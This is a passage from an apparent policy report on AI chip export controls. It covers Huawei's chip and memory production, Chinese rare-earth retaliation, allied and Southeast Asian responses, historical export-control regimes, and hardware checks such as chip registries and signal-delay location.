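Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access to the two models when everyone else did, with no warning and no contractual right to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that the state where the developer is based can withdraw it within days, even from allies. They acknowledge that most successful break-ins still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords, which a country can fix without a frontier model, but they expect the dependence to become more dangerous as models improve.

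Few countries can avoid depending on foreign AI by training their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for this training, and the cost of a leading model has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a combination of cheaper measures instead. Governments could negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, and keep enough data-centre capacity at home to run models that others have trained. They could also keep open-weight models in reserve, since no government can switch off a copy that someone else has already downloaded.

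The best models for that last purpose are Chinese. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable came back, and promised to release its weights before the end of July. The next day President Xi told an audience in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (quoted in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026). More of his listeners had reason to agree after June, though he would no doubt have said something similar in any year.

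A country that turns to K3 is still partly subject to American export law. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits each. The parameters alone would fill the memory of ten H200s, and a national service would need thousands of chips. Most countries would have to buy those from Nvidia, under whatever licence terms applied that year. Access to future Chinese models is no more certain, because Beijing could block the release of the next one abroad.

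## China's response: home-made chips, refused purchases and retaliation

China has strong AI models, but it still relies on foreign chips, memory and machinery, which lets foreign governments restrict its AI. Its government is trying to end that reliance and has discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows them to have. It has also used its control over critical minerals to resist American pressure. The success of these efforts will largely determine how long the United States has any leverage through chips, whether it wants to use that leverage for restraint or to gain a lead.

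### Making an AI chip in China

The main stages of making an AI chip are design, fabrication, memory and packaging. China has companies at every stage, though some are much further behind than others.

China's chip industry is strongest in design. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, written for Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the best Western AI chip was roughly ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast by mid-2025.

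Fabrication is harder because China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It makes Huawei's Ascend processors on older machines that need several passes to print the finest patterns. Fewer than half of the chips it makes this way reportedly work, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC, so SMIC has to process at least 1.8 times as many wafers to get the same number of working chips.

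Even so, SMIC probably has enough wafers. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend processors. SMIC uses much of the rest for phone chips, which are smaller and more profitable. Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

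Memory is the tightest point in the chain. An HBM stack consists of several memory dies piled on top of each other and connected by vertical wires that run through the silicon. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of computer memory, was only a couple of years behind its foreign rivals in ordinary memory in 2025, but it had shipped very little HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910C, takes about eight stacks:

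2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

Packaging is less of an obstacle, because Chinese companies can use older bonding machines that are slower but don't cost much more. Chinese packaging specialists such as JCET and Tongfu are preparing to do the stacking that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do themselves, so a control that covered only CXMT would miss part of the process.

### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

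Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs and most of the rest the older 910B. By Blablová and Rahman's performance figures, the 2025 shipments equal about 550,000 H100s, and both years together about 750,000. That is reasonably close to ChinaTalk's count of 904,000 H100-equivalents for all Chinese-made chips. But Blablová and Rahman cited reports of only 200,000 Ascends in 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025. Forecasts warrant caution because analysts disagreed by a factor of two or more even about chips Huawei had already made.

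Many of these home-made chips contained foreign-made parts. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of the export rules, and it bought memory that Samsung had sold to other Chinese customers. A 910C contains two processor dies and a 910B contains one, so the 2024 and 2025 shipments needed about 2 million dies, and TSMC's alone would have been enough.

Samsung sold China 11.4 million HBM stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between when BIS announced the memory control in December 2024 and when exporters had to comply. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. Patel and colleagues expected China to use up this stock by the end of 2025, after which Huawei would have to rely on CXMT for HBM. They forecast that Huawei's output of 910Cs would fall to about 300,000 in 2026, even though SMIC would have the capacity to make enough processors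 for more than 5 million.

Their own numbers suggest a slightly later shortage. If a 910B takes half as much memory as a 910C, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 used about 8 million memory stacks. Some of the other 5 million presumably went to Chinese rivals such as Cambricon, but if Huawei had kept them all, it could have made about 600,000 more 910Cs.

The forecast was right that supply would stay short. Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). This is consistent with a memory shortage, but output could have fallen to 300,000 or risen well above it. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei has also started using its own memory, which the 2025 forecast did not account for.

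Patel and colleagues wrongly predicted that Nvidia and AMD would have effectively no competition in China once the foreign memory ran out. By June 2026, Huawei and Cambricon were gaining market share while Nvidia retreated (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese chips will reach the 90 per cent share Nvidia held a few years earlier. Chinese chipmakers could gain share without outproducing Nvidia because the US and Chinese governments were both keeping Nvidia out.

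Blablová and Rahman's forecast has been more accurate so far. They expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind and Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least a few more years.

### Ascend and Nvidia compared

The 910C performs about 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly three-quarters of the H100's peak and a third of the B200's. The B200 also has two and a half times the 910C's memory bandwidth and does about twice as much computation per dollar and per watt. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs, with a total peak processing power of about 130 B200s. This uses more electricity, which China can supply more easily than advanced chips.

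Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026, in Russian) reports that it will have 288 gigabytes of memory that moves 9.6 terabytes a second. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, has the same amount of memory but moves 8 terabytes a second. Peddie warns that Huawei has yet to back some of its numbers with a data sheet. The 960DT also needs more than twice as many gigabytes of memory as the 910C, so each chip will use more of Huawei's scarcest component if memory remains the bottleneck.

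China trails the US more in chip volume than in chip quality. About 220,000 B300s would match the processing power of all the Ascends that Huawei was expected to ship in 2025. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone equalled three to four times that year's Ascend output.

Software also widens the gap. Developers complain that Huawei's programming platform crashes often and is poorly documented, and Huawei has sent engineers to help large customers move their code from Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. Patel and colleagues say that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's training of a model. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Chinese companies have switched to domestic chips for that first.

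### Why Beijing refuses chips that Washington allows

Beijing began to discourage purchases soon after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025. At the end of that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that it could. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Chinese companies still bought licensed H200s in 2026.

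The regulator may have genuinely feared that the chips could be switched off remotely, since members of Congress were proposing that exported chips report their location. Belfield's plan for a restraint regime would add both location reporting and remote off-switches to chips in its third phase. These features are meant to make verification possible, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to buy from Huawei.

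Industrial policy provides a simpler motive. Refusing some Nvidia chips guarantees domestic chipmakers a market and protects Chinese companies from sudden changes in American policy. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a research academy under China's commerce ministry, said of US export controls that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses" in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Global Times is a state-run newspaper, but BIS's record since April 2025 largely supports his claim.

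China's requests in trade talks also suggest that HBM was holding back Huawei's production. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators in 2025 asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM and did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

Supporters of managed sale mostly assume that a laboratory chooses its supplier. If the Chinese government can overrule that choice, Washington cannot make Chinese laboratories dependent on American chips just by offering good ones at a fair price. The offer may even help Beijing, which can let in enough H200s to keep its laboratories competitive and refuse the rest to protect Huawei.

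China's refusal to buy American chips has not ended its dependence on them. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggling. Beijing could thus reserve the domestic market for Chinese chips while Chinese companies trained models on Nvidia's abroad. BIS's November 2026 rule threatens that arrangement. Chen Jing, an analyst at a Chinese technology institute, told Global Times that the H20s and H200s already in China could support companies' present operations for another six to twelve months. Companies would run into difficulty when they needed larger clusters for the next generation of models.

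### Minerals as retaliation

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. Gallium and germanium are used in radar, fast electronics and infrared sensors. Small amounts of the rare earths dysprosium and terbium keep the magnets in electric cars and missiles strong at high temperatures. China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023.

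On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on HBM, China's commerce ministry stopped approving exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with few exceptions. It also banned all dual-use exports to American military users. The announcement, reprinted by the Guangxi news site 广西新闻网 in *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), adopted the American practice of applying export law abroad by making anyone in any country legally liable for passing the Chinese goods on to Americans.

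In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, but this followed President Trump's worldwide tariffs. Shortages of rare-earth magnets then gave China something to trade for chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume GPU sales to get magnet shipments moving again.

The larger escalation came that autumn. On 29 September, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some processing equipment, battery technology and industrial diamonds. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much like the American foreign direct product rule. China planned to decide case by case whether to license exports used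 to make the most advanced chips, which would have given it some say over TSMC's supplies.

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October rules and the mineral ban of December 2024 for about a year, and the US suspended its new ownership rule. China kept the April licence requirement for seven rare earths and the ban on exports to military users, so it could still see who was buying some of its most important materials and block sales.

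### November 2026

The Chinese controls would have returned automatically when their suspensions expired. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned in September that their return could halt production of everything from smartphones to fighter jets. On 9 November, a day before the October rules were due to return, China extended their suspension to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that both governments formalised an extension of the truce that day.

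BIS issued the remote-access rule a week later. On 17 November, China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, and promised "necessary" measures in response, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", as translated in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

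China could have carried out the threat simply by letting its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban expire, as it was due to do on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). By 1 December, China had announced no countermeasure aimed at the chip rule.

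The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several reasons for China to wait before retaliating. China wanted to see how strictly BIS would enforce the rule. Xi was due to meet Trump again in December and wanted calm before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Trump had also persuaded Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, which a former CIA official called a "huge victory" for China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University did not think the extension was a reward for Huang's return. He said China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce and still had "a re-escalation switch".

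China still retaliated against other American measures during the truce. In June 2026 it put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*). It justified this by pointing to a Pentagon blacklist of Chinese companies (Xu, 2026, *China vows to pursue US tariff cuts while decrying 'malicious' trade acts*). In August it tightened exports of drones and drone parts, citing other American restrictions (China Daily, 2026, *China hits back at US with countermeasures*). Its inaction in November therefore looks like a decision about this particular rule.

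### Which responses the controls caused

A Chinese measure that follows an American one is not necessarily a result of it. Comparing the dates and the stated reasons gives a rough test:

| Chinese step | What came before it | Would it probably have come without the chip controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to replace foreign chips | Industrial plans of 2015 and 2017 | Yes |
| Huawei's own factories, from about 2022 | The US cut off Huawei's foreign chip supply in 2020 | Yes, because of the earlier measures against Huawei |
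| Stockpiling of memory and tools in 2024 | Press reports of coming US rules | Mostly no |
| Mineral ban, December 2024 | BIS's memory rule the day before | Not at that time |
| Seven rare earths, April 2025 | US tariffs | Yes |
| Discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips, 2025 | The H20 ban and its reversal | Probably later and more weakly |
| Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | BIS's ownership rule, in the middle of a trade war | Perhaps, in another form |
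| Company lists, June 2026 | A Pentagon blacklist | Yes |

China's December 2024 minerals ban is the clearest case of retaliation for chip controls. The rare-earth controls are a weaker example because the first of them responded only to tariffs. China can also prepare a measure in advance and wait for a US action to justify it. The October 2025 rules were so detailed that officials had probably been drafting them well before BIS acted in September.

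The effect on home production is harder to work out because the chip controls push it in opposite directions. Denying finished chips gives Chinese buyers a reason to turn to Huawei, but denying memory and machinery makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Patel and colleagues' figures suggest that the memory shortage alone reduced potential output in 2026 from over 5 million chips to about 300,000. This comparison covers only the effect of the memory control. If the US had never restricted finished chips, Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more from Nvidia, and Huawei might have sold fewer Ascends even with all the memory it wanted.

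A US government that mainly wanted leverage might therefore have done better to restrict chipmaking equipment and memory from the start and keep selling finished chips. China would have had less demand for substitutes and less ability to make them. But its laboratories would have had far more compute, and Beijing's refusals to buy US chips suggest it would still have protected part of the market for Huawei.

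### Deterrence and bargaining

The US and China can now each badly damage the other's industry by withholding something. The most hopeful view is that this makes both more careful. Since the truce, neither has repeated the escalation of autumn 2025. China did not immediately retaliate against a major chip rule, and the US government kept the option of approving licences under that rule case by case.

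But the threat of mineral controls did not stop BIS from issuing the rule. A government that wants to tighten a control has to weigh the benefit against the harm retaliation would do, multiplied by its probability. Suppose American officials value a new chip rule at 10 and put the harm from retaliation at 30. They will go ahead if they think the chance of retaliation is below one in three. Each time China threatens countermeasures and then waits, they may lower their estimate of that chance. China can avoid this only if it gains something less visible from the threat, such as lenient enforcement.

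Both threats also weaken over time, because the United States is seeking other sources of minerals and China is expanding its memory and chip production. Each government has reason to use its leverage before the other escapes it. This makes the arrangement less stable than nuclear deterrence, where neither side expects to be safe from the other's weapons within a few years. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026), a column reposted by ChinaTechNews, argues that the two countries have done nothing to reassure each other and are preparing for another round. The short extensions support this view. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed at the United States and kept its licensing system, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).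 The day after China extended the mineral suspension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

Mineral shortages also take effect faster than chip shortages. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, whereas a laboratory denied new chips can keep using its old ones for years. In a crisis, the US government would therefore face pressure to settle first. If Lutnick's account is right, this happened in 2025, when the government allowed chip exports in exchange for magnets. American officials could face the same pressure to drop a limit they had imposed for safety reasons, even if those reasons were good.

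China's control over rare earths might help enforce an agreement to restrain AI. If the United States broke the agreement, chip suppliers would probably not punish it, but China could by withholding rare earths. However, this would hurt carmakers and weapons factories long before it slowed an AI laboratory, and American voters might blame China for the damage instead of the laboratory that broke the rules.

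## Allied controls and whether they could become a shared regime

BIS issued the October 2022 rule before any other supplier country had agreed to match it. Allied governments have no vote on which chips need a licence or which Chinese companies go on the Entity List. But Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the machinery China would need to replace Nvidia's chips, and Taiwan and South Korea supply most of the fabrication and memory. The US government has therefore spent four years getting all four countries to act, partly by agreement and partly through the foreign direct product rule.

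### Dutch and Japanese machinery

For most of a year, the October 2022 rule made American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research give up orders that their foreign competitors could still fill. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on export controls in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's controls took effect that July. They cover 23 types of equipment for cleaning, coating, etching, printing and inspecting wafers, and exporters need an individual licence for sales outside a group of 42 friendly countries and territories. The Dutch controls followed in September and cover ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Neither country's rules name China. Since 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government had also withheld the licence ASML needed to ship its extreme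 ultraviolet machines to China.

These were national decisions under national law, but the US government had ways to pressure its allies. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over shipments of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories, however little American content the machines contained. Dutch rules did not cover either model at the time. Eleven months later, the Dutch government adopted the American restriction by extending its own licensing to both models. This gave it back the licensing decision, and ASML now applies to The Hague for permission instead of Washington.

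In December 2024, BIS made something like a standing offer to other governments, which could spare their exporters US licensing requirements by writing similar rules themselves. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) describes new foreign direct product rules, one of which applies to specially marked companies on the Entity List. BIS exempted equipment exported from Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own, but not equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

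Both allied governments also worry about Chinese military use of chips, and Japan in particular might have acted without much pressure. It is hard to tell how much of their cooperation is voluntary when the United States can impose the rule whether or not they agree.

The slow negotiations gave Chinese factories time to stock up. In the first quarter of 2024, China accounted for 49 per cent of ASML's machine sales, many of them models that did not yet need a Dutch licence. Allies also face retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, which left European carmakers short of parts. Nexperia does not make AI chips, but the episode showed the Dutch government how damaging a larger dispute might be.

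### Taiwanese factories and Korean memory

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because American law required it to. Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list only in June 2025, after Huawei had obtained millions of TSMC's dies through intermediaries. The listing gives Taiwanese officials their own legal reason to search a warehouse in Hsinchu, which BIS can't do.

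South Korea produces most of the world's high-bandwidth memory but has had the least say in the controls. BIS's memory rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American equipment. Both companies also run large factories in China that need American tools and parts. BIS gave those factories open-ended permission to import them in 2023, cancelled it in August 2025 and then approved supplies for 2026 only. The companies must now ask for the next year's supplies while deciding how closely to follow American rules on memory. Ministers from the United States, Japan and South Korea have held an "inaugural" meeting on commerce and industry, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement*, but such consultation does not give South Korea a vote.

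### Pax Silica and the MATCH Act

Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to a common institution. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel were among the early signatories, and the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India followed. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, although *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reports continuing tension over American plans to restrict ASML further. Signatories promise to cooperate on minerals, chips and data centres and to protect sensitive technology. The declaration doesn't create a common control list or an inspection body, and signing it doesn't exempt a country from BIS controls. Singapore, for example, was one of the five countries to which BIS applied the new licence requirement in November 2026.

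The plans that worried the Dutch are in the MATCH Act, one of three chip bills that Congress is attaching to its annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so restricting servicing would affect machines China already has. Negotiators softened an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted tools in China. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

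The second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for some other advanced chips. The third, the Chip Security Act, deals with chip tracking. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to go into the defence bill, though Congress had yet to vote on the final text.

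The MATCH Act would make US policy toward allies more openly coercive. The 2023 understanding let the Netherlands and Japan draft their own rules at their own pace, whereas the bill would give them 150 days to meet an American standard. This might well produce tighter and more uniform controls, but it would also give Chinese factories five months to place orders. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

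### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

The Southeast Asian countries that now need licences for advanced chips had no part in writing the rule, but so far they have mostly complied. Singapore was anxious about its reputation because Megaspeed is based there. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws. In return, the government began asking for trusted access to the technology for Singapore businesses. Two ministries were exploring ways to provide it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), and the digital minister, Josephine Teo, also raised the issue in San Francisco (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions,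 seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a hub for sending American chips on to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule. Ang writes that earlier in the year Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary, in an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found server racks missing their processors.

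Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Even before BIS announced the rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026) and asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and which services data centres could still provide to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

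Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules because it did not know who was importing the chips. He asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia had already told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with Megaspeed and six related companies. The government was willing to help, but four years after the first controls it still could not identify the importers.

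Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation the same day, saying Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). BIS's rule covers advanced chips sent to Malaysia, not chips made there, so he was presumably describing a separate part of the trade talks. On 6 December he called the restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control for now (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

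Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) saw a risk to the region's reputation, and the article also identifies a chance to toughen oversight. The region's governments might well build customs checks and registers that a shared regime could use later. But their present motive is to keep their supply of American chips, so they would have little reason to continue if they found another supplier.

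### Three earlier supplier regimes

Governments have coordinated controls on sensitive exports several times since 1945. Three of these arrangements treated buyers very differently:

| Regime | Who was bound | How a buyer could gain access | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 Western and allied governments by the end, without a treaty | A case-by-case exception, which any member could veto | Import certificates, and visits by the seller for some computers |
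| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Supplier governments, politically but not legally | Accept international safeguards | IAEA inspectors |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 governments, each deciding its own sales | Apply to the exporting government | None, apart from members' reports to each other |

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. It controlled computers by a performance score, as BIS now does with chips. A Soviet institute could do very little to earn access, because the restriction depended on its country's bloc. Hungary was removed from the list in 1992, after it gave up communism and set up its own export controls. CoCom was also poor at detecting violations. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that could make quieter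 submarine propellers, and CoCom found out from a whistleblower.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, met in London the next year. Their 1978 guidelines listed items that a member should export only if the buyer placed them under IAEA safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group began requiring most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Buyers therefore knew what they had to do, and the IAEA, rather than the seller, checked whether they had done it. But the rule has been subject to political pressure, and in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India.

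The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its members, who include Russia but not China, set the control lists by consensus, and each decides how to apply them. If one member refuses to export an item, another can still sell it. Consensus has been very hard to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 the United States and several allies introduced matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology outside the arrangement.

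### Which precedent the chip controls resemble

The chip controls most resemble CoCom. They are aimed mainly at one rival, a Chinese company can't qualify for access by behaving well, and most checks rely on sellers' paperwork and occasional visits. But they are less collective, because BIS can loosen or tighten them without any ally's consent. A CoCom member could not have approved an exception in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds without the other members' agreement.

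CoCom also offers a parallel for Malaysia and Singapore. In the 1980s the United States gave neutral countries such as Switzerland and Finland easier licensing if they adopted comparable controls. Singapore's request for trusted access is in effect a request for a similar arrangement, and BIS could grant it without changing China's position.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the obvious model for people who hope to turn the chip controls into a restraint regime, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows its central idea. But the nuclear suppliers had two advantages over chip suppliers. The IAEA had existed since 1957 and the NPT had been in force since 1970, so when suppliers began to demand safeguards, there was already an inspectorate to carry them out. Governments have imposed chip controls before anyone has built an equivalent inspectorate. The Soviet Union also belonged to the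 NSG from the start, because both superpowers feared new nuclear states, whereas the informal group of chip suppliers exists to keep out China, the other leading power.

The United States and China might find a common interest in, for example, keeping large AI clusters away from terrorists or unstable governments. A shared regime would become more practical once China exports AI chips in quantity, since buyers could then easily get around a suppliers' agreement that left out Huawei. A Chinese chip industry would weaken American control, but it might also give Beijing a place in a suppliers' agreement and a reason to want common rules.

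CoCom did not become a shared regime. When its purpose disappeared, its members closed it and created Wassenaar, which includes their former adversary but has much less power. This suggests that admitting a rival without agreeing what buyers must do or who will check compliance produces a fairly weak institution. One case cannot prove, however, that groups formed to deny technology to a rival never become shared regimes.

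Any group of chip suppliers would also need Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. Taiwan isn't a member of the NSG or Wassenaar, though it follows much of their practice. Nuclear safeguards suggest a partial solution. Taiwan does not belong to the IAEA either, but the agency's inspectors work there under agreements that involve the United States. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept such an arrangement for TSMC, which matters far more to the world than Taiwan's reactors do.

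Even if the allied controls became a shared regime modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), they would not restrain the leading AI developers. The NSG requires safeguards on all nuclear material only in states without nuclear weapons, so it never stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from building more bombs. An equivalent for chips could make Malaysia or Saudi Arabia accept inspections without limiting what American laboratories train. Restraining the leading countries would require something closer to the arms control treaties the superpowers negotiated with each other, and both sides would have to be able to check compliance.

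### How ready the checks are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys 20 technical mechanisms that governments could use for this and rates them on four levels. A "currently deployable" mechanism already works somewhere. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no new science, one that "requires R&D" has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. The table gives the ratings for the four most relevant mechanisms, together with what each could show the two governments:

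| Check | Rating | What Washington could learn | What Beijing could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | Whether declared Chinese clusters match what inspectors find | The same about American clusters, if its inspectors get in |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Who last held each exported chip | How many chips American laboratories have, if the registry covers them |
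| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software; R&D for a tamper-resistant version | That an exported chip is not in China | That declared American chips are where their owners say |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D | What a Chinese laboratory used its chips for | What an American laboratory used its chips for |

Under present plans, a registry would record chips exported to countries such as Malaysia but not chips used in the United States, so Beijing could not use it to learn about data centres in Texas. Much the same system could also cover the United States, but the US government would have to agree to be included.

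Nearly all the checks that the survey rates as best suited to a treaty are still in research, with inspection the main exception. The survey cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, so work that started in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. It forecasts that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough to impose such features until about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one.

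### A registry of chips

A registry like the one Belfield proposes could identify each chip by tiny physical irregularities that a counterfeiter can't easily copy, though researchers have yet to show that this is secure and practical at scale. Registering advanced chips at the factory is realistic because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features below 14 nanometres.

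Catching an unregistered chip later is harder. Border officials can detect smuggled uranium because it is radioactive, but a server full of AI chips looks like any other server. A registry works best when someone compares it with other records, such as customs data or a data centre's electricity use. Johari's request for a customer list is, in effect, a request for the registry's Malaysian entries.

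For a rival to trust the registry, it would have to include chips made for domestic use. China would have to register Huawei's Ascend chips, and the United States would have to register its laboratories' chips, including any used for military work. Inspectors would need to check the entries against a sample of actual machines. A count of chips reveals a good deal about a country's military and commercial plans, so both governments might prefer to give it to a neutral body rather than to each other.

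### Finding a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server at a known place can therefore send a chip a random number, wait for the chip to sign it with a secret key, and calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 150 kilometres to this distance.

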